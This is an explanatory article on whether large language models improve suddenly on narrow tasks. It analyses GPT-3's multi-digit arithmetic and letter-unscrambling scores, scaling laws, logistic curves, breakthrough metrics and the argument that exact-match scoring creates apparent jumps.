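# Sudden improvement on narrow tasks in large language models: letter scrambling, multi-digit arithmetic and what they say about forecasting

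## Background: how ability is plotted against scale

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers make one by training a neural network (a very large formula with adjustable numbers) on a huge collection of writing. Bigger training runs have so far mostly produced better models, but the improvement is uneven. On a few narrow tasks, such as adding long numbers or unscrambling letters, scores jump, meaning that they stay close to zero for small models and then rise fast as models get larger.

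The standard early examples come from GPT-3, a family of eight models from OpenAI. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that the largest model added three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time, while the next largest managed less than 10%. People have disagreed ever since about why. The larger model may have learned a procedure that the smaller one lacked, or ability may have risen gradually with size, with scoring too strict to show it.

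### What training does

A model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that often hold several letters or digits. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted byte-pair encoding, a compression method, to language. The method builds the list of tokens by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A common word becomes one token and a rare word several, which matters for any task about single letters.

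Given some text, the network assigns each token on its list a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. This step repeats over billions of tokens. Nobody is deliberately teaching the model addition or anagrams at this stage, so any ability it gains at them is a by-product of learning to predict text.

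Loss is the average penalty a model receives when predicting the next token of text it has not trained on, and lower is better. The penalty for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero if the model was certain of the right token. A model that gave equal probability to each of about 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

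Scale means the size of a training run, and there are three common ways to measure it: the number of parameters, the amount of training data in tokens, and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes. A rule of thumb ties them together:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the network makes its prediction, and working out the adjustments afterwards takes about twice as many operations. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The smallest has 125 million parameters and trained on the same number of tokens, which took 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest model therefore used about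 1,400 times as much compute as the smallest.

### Loss follows a law, and task scores need not

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that loss falls as a power law in each measure of scale, as long as the other two are not holding the model back. For training compute C, spent as efficiently as possible, the fitted law was

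loss = (C₀ / C)^0.050

with C₀ a constant that depends on details such as the token list. A power law has a simple meaning: multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. With this exponent, ten times the compute leaves 89% of the loss, whether the run was tiny or enormous to begin with. Doubling the parameters leaves 95%. If both axes of a graph are logarithmic, the relation is a straight line, and a developer can lay a ruler along the small runs and read off the loss of a large one. Brown and colleagues carried the compute trend two further orders of magnitude with GPT-3 and saw only small deviations.

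A scaling law of this kind is an observed regularity that nobody has derived from first principles. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason for the power law as still unclear. The line also can't continue forever, since loss has to flatten somewhere above zero. The exact numbers are less certain than the shape. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling law estimates hard to reproduce, and estimates from small models unreliable. Still, the smooth fall of loss is one of the best-established findings in the field.

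It is much less clear how accurate a model with a given loss will be on a particular task. Loss is an average over all the text in the test set, and sums or anagrams make up a tiny part of that text, so loss can fall over years of progress while accuracy on addition stays the same. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports results for ten kinds of model across a range of compute budgets. Accuracy rose clearly with compute on eight standard tests. On WinoGrande, where a model has to pick which of two candidates a sentence refers to, accuracy stayed at chance at every budget (50.8% at 10²⁰ FLOP, against 50% for guessing). On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy fell as compute increased.

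Accuracy on WinoGrande did rise with scale in the GPT-3 family, from 52% for the smallest model to 70% for the largest, with no solved examples in the prompt. Even the smallest of these models took more than twice 10²⁰ FLOP to train. The two sets of runs used different training recipes, so they don't form a single curve, but the flat line at small scale was evidently a poor guide to how larger models would perform.

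Other work also finds a loose link between loss and task performance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that experiments from 2023 found models with identical loss but substantially different task results. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes test scores as noisy and only weakly tied to loss, partly because developers mix their training data differently. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) concludes that accuracy on standard tests scales predictably with compute, and gives a direct formula for it. These findings may be compatible, because the paper on proxy metrics mentions one such formula that fits accuracy well "when the task is above chance", and jumps begin at or near the floor, before that condition holds.

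### One sum, one anagram and the marking rule

To find out what a finished model can do, Brown and colleagues relied mainly on few-shot prompting. They put some solved examples into the model's input, added one unsolved question and let the model continue the text. No further training takes place and the parameters stay fixed. For the arithmetic tests the input held 50 solved sums, and for the unscrambling tests 100 solved words. (With a single example the method is one-shot prompting, and with only an instruction it is zero-shot.)

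One of the questions Brown and colleagues used was "What is 556 plus 497?" The correct answer is 1053. A model that fails to carry the 1 from the units column would write 1043, which scores zero even though three of its four digits are correct. Brown and colleagues found missed carries among the wrong answers they inspected.

One unscrambling question was "Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word: skicts =", and the answer is "sticks". A model that writes "stick" gets the first five letters right but still scores zero.

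Under this marking rule, called exact match, an answer counts as right only if every character is right. A partial-credit score would rise as the answer gets closer, for instance by giving 1043 three quarters of a mark if three of its four digits are correct. The rule also affects how well guessing can do. Guessing gets half the questions right on a test with two options, but on three-digit addition the best blind guess is 999, the most common total, which is right about once in a thousand questions. So under exact match a model can get considerably better at addition while still getting nearly every sum wrong.

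### The S-shaped curve

Steady progress on such a test is easier to describe in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. An accuracy of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and an accuracy of 1% means odds of about 1 to 100. On a hypothetical task, every tenfold rise in training compute raises the odds of a right answer tenfold, starting from a small model that gets one question right for every 1,000 it gets wrong.

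| Training compute (smallest model = 1) | Odds of a right answer | Accuracy | Gain over the row above, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | |
| 10 | 1 to 100 | 1% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1 to 10 | 9% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 41 |
| 10,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 41 |
| 100,000 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 8 |

The odds improve at the same rate from the first row to the last. On a plot of accuracy, however, the first three models lie near the bottom and the next two rise steeply. Multiplying a very small number by ten gives another small number, so the early progress adds few percentage points. The curve flattens again near the top because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

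This S-shape is the logistic curve, also known as a sigmoid. In symbols,

accuracy = 1 / (1 + (M / C)^a)

where M is the compute at which the model gets half the questions right and a sets how fast the odds grow. In the table a is 1. With a at 2, each tenfold rise in compute would multiply the odds by a hundred, and accuracy would go from 1% to 50% to 99% in two steps. That would look very sudden indeed, and the odds would still be improving at a constant rate.

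The example is artificial, but the shape is common in real data. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reports that Owen (2024) fitted logistic curves to scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, two large collections of test questions, as a function of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same curve to compare tests, with scores near 0% where a test is far too hard for a model and near 100% where it is far too easy. In that method, the curve's steepness depends on how widely a test's questions vary in difficulty. Scores on a mixed collection should therefore rise gradually, as models answer the easy questions correctly first and the hard ones later. Scores on a test of a thousand near-identical sums should rise over a narrower range.

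Fitted curves are least informative at the lower end. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a sigmoid to a different kind of training, in which rewards for good answers are used to adjust the parameters. Performance grows slowly, then accelerates sharply, then saturates. The fits were more stable when they excluded the earliest, low-compute part of the run, which is a sensible choice for predicting where a run will end up. However, a good fit to the upper part of a curve is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the rise from the flat part.

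### The axis and the size of the test

Graphs of ability against scale nearly always use a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each tenfold rise in compute takes up the same width. They do so because on an ordinary axis, seven of the eight GPT-3 models would fall in the leftmost 7% of the graph and the largest would be at the far right.

But the choice of axis changes the shape of the curve. On an ordinary axis, the accuracies in the table rise fastest at the very beginning, with no initial flat stretch, and then level off. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) gives a simpler example, in which accuracy is a straight-line function of the number of parameters, 25 + 0.3X. When X is 1, 10 and 100, accuracy is 25.3, 28 and 55. A logarithmic axis spaces these three points equally, so the straight line becomes a curve that rises slowly and then steeply. The choice of axis doesn't explain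 every jump, because when *a* is above 1, the logistic curve starts slowly on an ordinary axis too. And developers tend to think about compute in multiples, so a logarithmic axis is useful to anyone who wants to know what the next tenfold increase will bring.

The number of test questions also matters. Each GPT-3 arithmetic test had 2,000. A model with an accuracy of 0.1% gets about two of them right, and one with an accuracy of 1% gets about twenty. That difference is clear from the counts but barely visible on the graph. A still smaller model, with an accuracy of 0.01%, has about an 82% chance of getting none right. Its score would then be zero, the same as that of a model that can't add at all.

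On the task in the table, the expected numbers of right answers out of 2,000 are 2, 20, 182 and 1,000. On an imaginary second task, where the odds stay at 1 to 1,000 for the first three models and jump to 1 to 1 with the fourth, they are 2, 2, 2 and 1,000. Both graphs stay low and then rise steeply. Someone who had counted the three smaller models' right answers on the first task could have extended the trend in the odds and come close to the fourth result. Counting would not have helped on the second task, however many answers were checked, because the odds showed no trend before the fourth model.

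Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes a typical plot in which compute is on a logarithmic axis and performance is no better than trivial for a while, then rises sharply. Jason Wei and colleagues had already used the name "emergent abilities" for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei adds that extrapolating from the smaller models does not easily predict them. Plots like this started the argument, and they raise the questions of what has changed in the model and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

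## The GPT-3 results, and what counts as a sudden jump

Brown and colleagues made up the arithmetic and scrambling tests. They wanted tasks that were unlikely to appear word for word in the training data, so that a correct answer would suggest some reasoning on the spot. They gave all fifteen tests to all eight GPT-3 models, and a table in the paper's appendix lists every score. Much of the later debate about sudden improvement is about how to interpret that table.

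### Fifteen tests and eight models

Eight of the ten arithmetic tests involve adding or subtracting two whole numbers, with one test of each kind for two, three, four and five digits. Brown and colleagues drew the numbers at random from zero up to the largest number of that length, so the two-digit addition test includes a few problems like 7 plus 45, and subtraction answers can be negative. Another test involves multiplying two two-digit numbers, and the last combines three single-digit numbers with brackets, as in 6+(4*8). Each test has 2,000 problems.

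The five scrambling tests use the 10,000 most frequent words of 5 to 14 letters. The model receives a distorted word and has to write the original:

- cycled letters: "lyinevitab" for "inevitably"
- anagrams that keep only the first and last letter in place: "criroptuon" for "corruption"
- anagrams that keep the first two and last two letters in place: "opoepnnt" for "opponent"
- random insertion, with a punctuation mark or space after each letter: "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" for "succession"
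- reversed words: "stcejbo" for "objects"

These are the few-shot arithmetic scores, as percentages of answers exactly right. Each row is one model, named by its number of parameters (M for million, B for billion).

| Model | 2-digit + | 3-digit + | 4-digit + | 5-digit + | 2-digit − | 3-digit − | 4-digit − | 5-digit − | 2-digit × | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.35 | 1.70 |
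| 350M | 4.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 2.90 | 2.15 |
| 760M | 3.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 2.25 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.70 | 3.90 |
| 1.3B | 4.50 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.70 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.85 | 5.75 |
| 2.7B | 8.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 7.35 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 6.20 |
| 6.7B | 11.9 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 13.6 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 6.10 | 7.60 |
| 13B | 55.5 | 8.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 52.4 | 9.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 7.05 | 9.95 |
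| 175B | 100.0 | 80.4 | 25.5 | 9.30 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 26.8 | 9.90 | 29.2 | 21.3 |

The same models scored as follows on scrambling.

| Model | Cycled letters | Anagrams, outer letters kept | Anagrams, outer pairs kept | Random insertion | Reversed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 4.63 | 0.50 | 1.94 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 350M | 9.27 | 1.27 | 4.80 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 760M | 10.7 | 2.13 | 7.59 | 2.19 | 0.00 |
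| 1.3B | 14.5 | 3.05 | 9.87 | 4.18 | 0.17 |
| 2.7B | 16.7 | 3.81 | 12.6 | 6.61 | 0.24 |
| 6.7B | 21.9 | 5.49 | 18.9 | 11.0 | 0.30 |
| 13B | 27.7 | 8.38 | 25.6 | 27.3 | 0.42 |
| 175B | 37.9 | 15.1 | 39.7 | 67.2 | 0.44 |

(The running text of the paper gives slightly different figures for three of the scrambling tests, such as 66.9% for random insertion. The differences are too small to matter here.)

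The largest model got all 2,000 two-digit additions right, but its score fell to 80% with three digits, 25.5% with four and 9.3% with five. The next largest, the 13B model, solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and under 10% of the problems on each of the other eight arithmetic tests. On random insertion, the largest model recovered two words in three. On reversed words, it recovered 44 out of 10,000, and some of those may be palindromes like "level", which a model gets right by copying the input.

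In the addition tests, the 2.7B model scored about 9% on two-digit numbers, the 13B model scored about the same on three-digit numbers, and the 175B model did so on five-digit numbers. On each test, scores stay near zero across a range of model sizes, and that range is wider for longer numbers.

The number of solved examples in the prompt also makes a large difference to the same model's scores. In the Brown and colleagues table, the 13B model does better at addition with one example than with fifty, scoring 73% on two digits and 15% on three. With no examples it scores only 15% on two digits. The last step on two-digit addition, from 13B to 175B, is therefore a gain of 62 points with no examples, 27 with one and 45 with fifty. On random insertion, by contrast, the results look considerably more like a jump with a single example, where the two largest models score 7% and 45%, than with a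 hundred, where they score 27% and 67%.

### Memorised sums and missed carries

Brown and colleagues checked whether the largest model could have memorised the answers from its training text. They searched that text for the three-digit problems in their test, written either with symbols or with the operation in words, and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Even if the model had memorised all of them, they would account for less than one percentage point of its score on either operation.

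The search would have missed sums set out in a column or table, and it covered only three-digit problems. There are a million possible three-digit additions but only 10,000 two-digit ones, so memorization is a much more plausible explanation for the two-digit scores. Training text could also help without containing the exact sum. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) cites work in which models' arithmetic scores correlated strongly with how often the numbers in the problem occur in text. That correlation would be unlikely if the models applied one procedure equally well to all numbers, but it doesn't show that they look up answers.

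Brown and colleagues also took the missed carries among the wrong answers as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation rather than reciting a table. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model that had memorised only the hundred single-digit sums and applied them column by column would miss carries too.

However, a model that added every column correctly but never carried would get only about 55% of two-digit additions and 30% of three-digit ones right. Two random digits add up to 9 or less 55% of the time, and a three-digit addition avoids carrying only if this happens in both the units and the tens columns (0.55 × 0.55). The largest model scored 80% on three digits. Even if it got every carry-free problem right, it must have solved at least 72% of the problems that need a carry, so it was usually carrying.

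### Finnveden's plot against loss

Lukas Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, extrapolated the published few-shot scores to larger models. He sorted the benchmarks into the eleven categories that Brown and colleagues discuss, which treat arithmetic and scrambling separately. He rescaled each category so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best achievable score.

Finnveden put loss rather than model size on the horizontal axis, on a logarithmic scale, because all eight models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens. That is barely enough text for the largest model but far more than a compute-efficient run would use for a small one, so the small models are better than such a run would make them. A trend fitted to size would therefore understate how much a larger model gains when its developers choose size and data together. Using loss avoids this problem if models with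 equal loss are about equally good at the tasks. He was happy to assume this, and hoped that small deviations on single benchmarks would average out.

Most categories formed fairly straight lines with similar slopes. Finnveden named arithmetic, scrambling and ANLI as outliers. ANLI tests whether a model can judge if a statement is consistent with a short description. Its makers asked people to write questions that fooled a trained model, then trained a new model on those questions and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. GPT-3 models up to 13B stayed near chance (33%). On the last round the 175B model reached 40%, which he described as barely starting on an S-curve.

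He wrote that performance on arithmetic and scrambling "doesn't improve at all in the beginning, and then starts improving very fast". He counted this as some evidence that progress on particular tasks can be non-linear. But he mostly attributed it to the tasks being narrow, so that once a model begins to learn the trick, it can easily get nearly every instance right. He carried this interpretation over into his forecasts for AI as a whole.

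Those two readings are compatible, because non-linear progress describes the curve and the trick is a proposed reason for its shape. The reason is more informative than the description because it implies that the same shape should be rare on broad tasks that have no single trick.

His description of the curves fits three-, four- and five-digit arithmetic better than letter scrambling. The models up to 6.7B all score around 1% or less on those arithmetic tasks, but on cycled letters the score doubles from 4.6% for the smallest model to 9.3% for the next smallest, and rises with every larger model. Brown and colleagues called the arithmetic result "a significant jump" from the 13B model to the 175B one, but said that scrambling performance "tends to grow smoothly with model size", except on random insertion, where the slope turns upwards.

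From the smallest model to the largest, the eight models' mean scores across the five scrambling tests are 1.4, 3.1, 4.5, 6.4, 8.0, 11.5, 17.9 and 32.1%. The last increase is the largest, and 56% of it comes from one test, random insertion. Someone who sees only the average will therefore think the jump was more widely shared across the tests than it was.

### Averages, axes and a missing range of sizes

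Averaging across benchmarks also affects how sudden the overall improvement looks. Brown and colleagues' summary graph gives equal weight to 42 benchmarks, ten of which test arithmetic. The mean arithmetic score rises from 14% to 50% between the two largest models, which adds about 8 points to the overall average. Finnveden averaged by category instead, so arithmetic was one of eleven categories and added about 3 points. He found that the overall curve then accelerated much more gently at the end. He thought equal weights for categories were better, though hardly ideal, since they give one unusual test of word analogies the same weight as SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight benchmarks.

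When Finnveden plotted the summary graph against loss instead of model size and kept the averaging, however, the acceleration at the end became more pronounced. This fits his complaint about the training data. If the largest model got barely enough text, its extra parameters reduced loss less than they might have. The last two points are then closer together on the loss axis than on the size axis, so the same gain in score looks steeper.

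The sizes of the models matter most. From 125M to 13B, each model is between 1.7 and 2.8 times as large as the one before. The last is 13.5 times as large as the one before, or 3.75 doublings. The gains from one model to the next therefore cover steps of very different lengths. The next table divides each gain by the length of its step, measured first in doublings (as on a logarithmic axis) and then in billions of parameters (as on a linear one).

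| Step | 2.7B to 6.7B | 6.7B to 13B | 13B to 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-digit addition: gain in points | 0.15 | 7.5 | 72.0 |
| per doubling | 0.1 | 7.8 | 19.2 |
| per billion parameters | 0.04 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Random insertion: gain in points | 4.4 | 16.3 | 39.9 |
| per doubling | 3.3 | 17.0 | 10.6 |
| per billion parameters | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

Accuracy on random insertion rises most in the last step between models, from 13B to 175B parameters, but that step is a 13-fold increase in size, while the previous one, from 6.7B to 13B, is only twofold. Per doubling, accuracy rises fastest between 6.7B and 13B and then slows. On a linear axis of model size, it slows drastically. The upward turn at the end, which made this test stand out among the five, therefore appears only if the two steps are treated as equal.

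Three-digit addition is more robust. It does keep accelerating per doubling. On an ordinary axis it is fastest between 6.7B and 13B, but there is a real flat stretch before that on either axis. The counts are worth a look too. The 6.7B model got 18 additions right out of 2,000, and the 13B model got 168. In terms of odds, that is a tenfold improvement from a single doubling. Over the next 3.75 doublings the odds improved by a factor of 45, or about 2.7 per doubling, which is a good deal slower. The most abrupt change on the odds scale came before the famous jump, in the step where accuracy was still below 10%. (There is only one training run at each size, so it may be that one of the two models was a little unlucky or lucky.)

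No GPT-3 model exists between 13B and 175B parameters, so the shape of the curve in that range is a guess. If the odds of a correct answer rose by the same factor with each doubling of model size, a 48B model would have scored about 38% on three-digit addition. Adding that point to the graph would make the apparent jump look like a steep but gradual rise, though the existing data are equally consistent with a real jump.

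### Emergent abilities

The most common word for such curves is "emergent". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models" but is present in larger ones, and treats unpredictability as a consequence of that definition.

They collected cases from published results and noted the smallest model in each that scored clearly above chance. Some of these cases follow, with that model's training compute.

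| Ability (few-shot) | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13B | 2.3 × 10²² |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions on 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

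Gopher is a DeepMind model and PaLM is a Google model. The catalogue also covers prompting and training techniques that help only above a certain model size, and many tasks from BIG-Bench. The BIG-Bench tasks include an arithmetic test and a word-unscrambling test. On both, the scores of GPT-3 and LaMDA, another Google model, rise from near zero to clearly above zero.

The table lists three-digit addition as emerging at 13B, where the model still got more than nine in ten sums wrong. "Emergent" here means that accuracy has risen above near-zero, which is quite different from what most people picture when they hear that a model has suddenly learned to add. It is also debatable whether the ability was missing at 6.7B, since that model got 18 of the 2,000 additions right and blind guessing would get about two. The standard example therefore meets the definition only if "not present" means too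 rare to notice on a graph, rather than literally absent.

Wei and colleagues were aware that the judgement is subjective. To find out which kinds of BIG-Bench task tend to be emergent, two of them sorted all 210 tasks by hand and kept the label for cases where both were confident. They were also clear that a threshold belongs to a family of models and is no fixed property of the ability. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62B version of PaLM scored above random while the larger LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B did not, perhaps because of better training data or differences in architecture. (They also found that loss on some emergent tasks improves well before accuracy does, which is where the dispute about scoring starts.)

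The Word in Context results show that a model's flat scores across sizes don't rule out improvement at larger sizes. Given a single example, GPT-3 scored at chance at every size. Wei and colleagues recount that its developers suspected the model's design or training objective, and suggested trying a different kind of network. PaLM, which has broadly the same design, later rose above chance when its developers scaled it from 62B to 540B parameters.

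### A number for breakthroughs

The hand-sorting has a numerical counterpart. The contributors to BIG-Bench defined a score called breakthroughness in their paper, *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022). Take the scores y₁, y₂, …, yₙ of n models, from the smallest to the largest. Then

breakthroughness = I / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

where I is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest one does. The numerator is the overall improvement. The denominator is the size of a typical step from one model to the next. Because it uses the median, one or two huge steps leave it unchanged, so a curve that is flat nearly everywhere and rises once gets a very high value. A companion measure, linearity, has the mean in place of the median, and huge steps do pull that down. Eight models on a perfectly straight line have seven equal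 steps, which gives 7 on both.

The formula gives 321 for three-digit addition, 28 for random insertion, and 7 for both cycled letters and reversed words, using the few-shot scores in the GPT-3 table. Most people would rank the tasks the same way from looking at the curves. The scores separate random insertion from cycled letters and put three-digit addition far above the other tasks.

The exact values don't mean much, though. The 321 for three-digit addition depends on a typical step of 0.25 points, or five right answers out of 2,000. Leaving out the three smallest models lowers the value to 15, although the results for the models that improved are unchanged. On five-digit addition the median step is zero, so the formula divides by zero. With one example in the prompt instead of a hundred, the value for random insertion rises from 28 to 74. The formula also uses only the order of the models,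 so it treats a 13-fold increase in size the same as a twofold one. These problems make it a poor test of whether a given curve is sudden, though it is reasonable for picking interesting curves out of two hundred, which was roughly its original purpose.

### Four claims in one word

People who call an improvement sudden may mean that the rise is steep, that it ends near perfect accuracy, that nobody could have predicted it, or that it is discontinuous. These meanings often appear together in discussions of GPT-3, but they have different consequences for forecasting. A steep rise is no problem for a forecaster if everyone expected it, while a gradual rise might be a problem if it starts without warning.

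Accuracy on three-digit addition rose steeply, from under 1% to 80%, as the number of parameters grew 26-fold, from 6.7B to 175B. The previous 54-fold increase had gained less than one point. Random insertion also improved a lot over the same range, from 11% to 67%, but this followed steady growth from 0.1% to 11%, and the gain per doubling of parameters was already falling by the end. Accuracy on reversed words barely changed, going from 0.3% to 0.44%.

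The largest GPT-3 model scores above 90% on only three of the fifteen tests: two-digit addition, two-digit subtraction and three-digit subtraction. It gets 392 of 2,000 three-digit additions wrong, and about a third of the random insertion words. Finnveden's phrase about tasks being easy to get systematically right fits two-digit arithmetic well and three-digit arithmetic fairly well, but does not yet fit the rest. The other curves might have reached near-perfect accuracy with another tenfold increase in size, but the GPT-3 family has no larger model to check this.

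Whether a jump counts as unpredictable depends on which results the forecaster has and how she extrapolates from them. One simple method is to take the odds of a right answer for the smallest model and for a larger one, and assume that the odds keep growing by the same factor with each doubling of model size. For three-digit addition, this method predicts about 4% at 175B using models up to 6.7B, and 48% if the 13B model is included. The actual score was 80%. A forecaster without the 13B result would have been badly surprised, while one who had it would have expected a big improvement but still guessed too low.

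For random insertion, the same method predicts 86% from the models up to 6.7B and 91% with the 13B model included. The largest model actually scored 67%, so its improvement was smaller than the trend in the smaller models predicted, though it may have looked dramatic on the graph.

Extrapolating from smaller models overestimates the largest model's score on reversed words, whereas it underestimates the score on addition. The 1.3B model reversed 17 words correctly and the 13B model 42. Extending that trend predicts about 116 words at 175B, but the 175B model got only 44. Anyone who expected reversing letters to improve as suddenly as removing symbols would have overestimated the score by even more. Failures to improve are also surprises, but they attract less attention because they don't produce a striking curve.

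All of these calculations were made in hindsight. In 2020 a forecaster would have had to choose the odds scale in advance and trust it to hold for a model more than ten times the size of any in the series, and the answer changes with the choice of starting model. Still, the calculations show that "emergent" and "unpredictable" are separate properties. Wei and colleagues present unpredictability as following from their definition, but the definition implies only that a straight line through the near-zero accuracies would have missed the rise, and there are other ways to extrapolate.

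A **discontinuous** curve has a break at some size, so that moving from just below that size to just above it changes the score by a finite amount, however close together the two sizes are. Eight points cannot establish a break, because one can always draw a continuous curve through them. For three-digit addition, the data show only that most of the rise happened somewhere between 13B and 175B, which is as consistent with a smooth climb over nearly four doublings as with a break. The random insertion results give no particular reason to suspect a break, since the score had already risen well by 13B, and the reversed words results give none at all. Looking for a break would require training many models at closely spaced sizes, with several seeds at each.

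### What carries over from physics

Wei and colleagues also call these changes phase transitions, by which they mean a dramatic change in overall behaviour that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. They trace the broader idea to *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. The term has a stricter meaning in physics, where a phase transition happens when a control variable such as temperature passes a critical value and some large-scale property of the material changes in a way that no smooth function can describe. When water boils at normal pressure, its density drops by a factor of about 1,600 at a single temperature. As iron heats up to 770°C, its magnetisation falls continuously to zero, but the slope of the curve changes abruptly at that temperature.

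Strictly, a break of this kind exists only in an infinitely large system. With a finite number of particles, the curve is smooth and gets steeper as the number grows. A kettle of water holds so many molecules that the curve is indistinguishable from a true break.

As in physics, a modest change in a control variable, here scale, can go with a large change in a language model's behaviour over a narrow range. This fairly describes three-digit addition. On this evidence, the mathematical break does not carry over, for the reasons given above about the eight data points. The comparison between small and large systems is also hard to apply. A physicist can fix the number of molecules and vary the temperature, then repeat this with larger systems to check that the curve sharpens. With the GPT-3 models, size is itself the control variable, so there is no separate family of systems to compare.

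Unpredictability doesn't carry over either, because a sharp physical change is predictable to anyone who knows its threshold. Water always boils at the same temperature at a given pressure, so an engineer with a table of boiling points can plan around the change to within a fraction of a degree.

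## Whether all-or-nothing scoring creates the jump

A test score can jump while the model behind it improves steadily, because the score also depends on how the test turns answers into marks. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that reported jumps can come about in this way, with GPT-3's arithmetic as their main example. Their argument has four premises:

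- As models grow, the probability they give to each correct token rises smoothly.
- Exact match and multiple-choice marking convert that probability into marks very unevenly, so a smooth rise in probability can become a late, steep rise in the score.
- Tests have too few questions to register the rare successes of small models, whose low scores then look like zero.
- Developers train few large models, so the steep part of the curve has hardly any points on it.

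If all four are true, an ability can seem to appear suddenly on a graph even though no model in the series changed abruptly. The three researchers became more careful about how many real cases this explains. In the preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, they called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the published version, they called it "possibly responsible for some" and added a section on limitations, where they warn readers not to conclude that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

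### From one token to a whole answer

Suppose the correct answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. Suppose also that the tokens are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Then the probabilities multiply. The chance of getting two tokens right is p × p, and the chance of getting all of them right is

exact match = p^L

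By contrast, a partial-credit score that counts wrong tokens has an expected value of L × (1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises.

| Chance of getting one token right (p) | Wrong tokens expected in a 5-token answer | Exact match, 2 tokens | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 81% | 59% | 35% |
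| 0.95 | 0.25 | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 98% | 95% | 90% |

When a model's per-token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.8, it makes an average of 1.5 fewer mistakes per five-token answer, and its exact-match score rises by 30 points. Going from 0.8 to 0.99 removes slightly less than one further mistake but adds 62 points.

To bring in scale, Schaeffer and colleagues use the link between probability and loss. The loss on a token is −ln p, so p = e^(−loss). If the loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, then

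exact match = e^(−L × (c/N)^a)

where c and a are constants. On a logarithmic axis this curve lies near zero for small N, then climbs and levels off, much like the published graphs.

In this formula, a longer answer moves the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without making it steeper. Multiplying L by five has the same effect as dividing N by 5^(1/a), so when a is 1, a model needs five times as many parameters to do as well on five-token answers as on one-token answers. Exact match therefore keeps the score near zero over a range of sizes where partial credit is already rising. How steeply the score then climbs depends on a, the rate at which the loss on the answer falls.

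Loss on the answers has to fall quickly as models grow to reproduce the GPT-3 results. For average text, doubling the parameters cuts loss by only about 5%. If loss on the answers to sums fell that slowly, going from 10% to 90% exact match would take about 60 doublings. GPT-3 went from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition in fewer than four doublings, so loss on sums must behave quite differently from loss on text in general. The smooth fall of average loss is therefore weak evidence that ability on sums improves smoothly. This doesn't refute Schaeffer and colleagues, who offer the power law only as an illustration.

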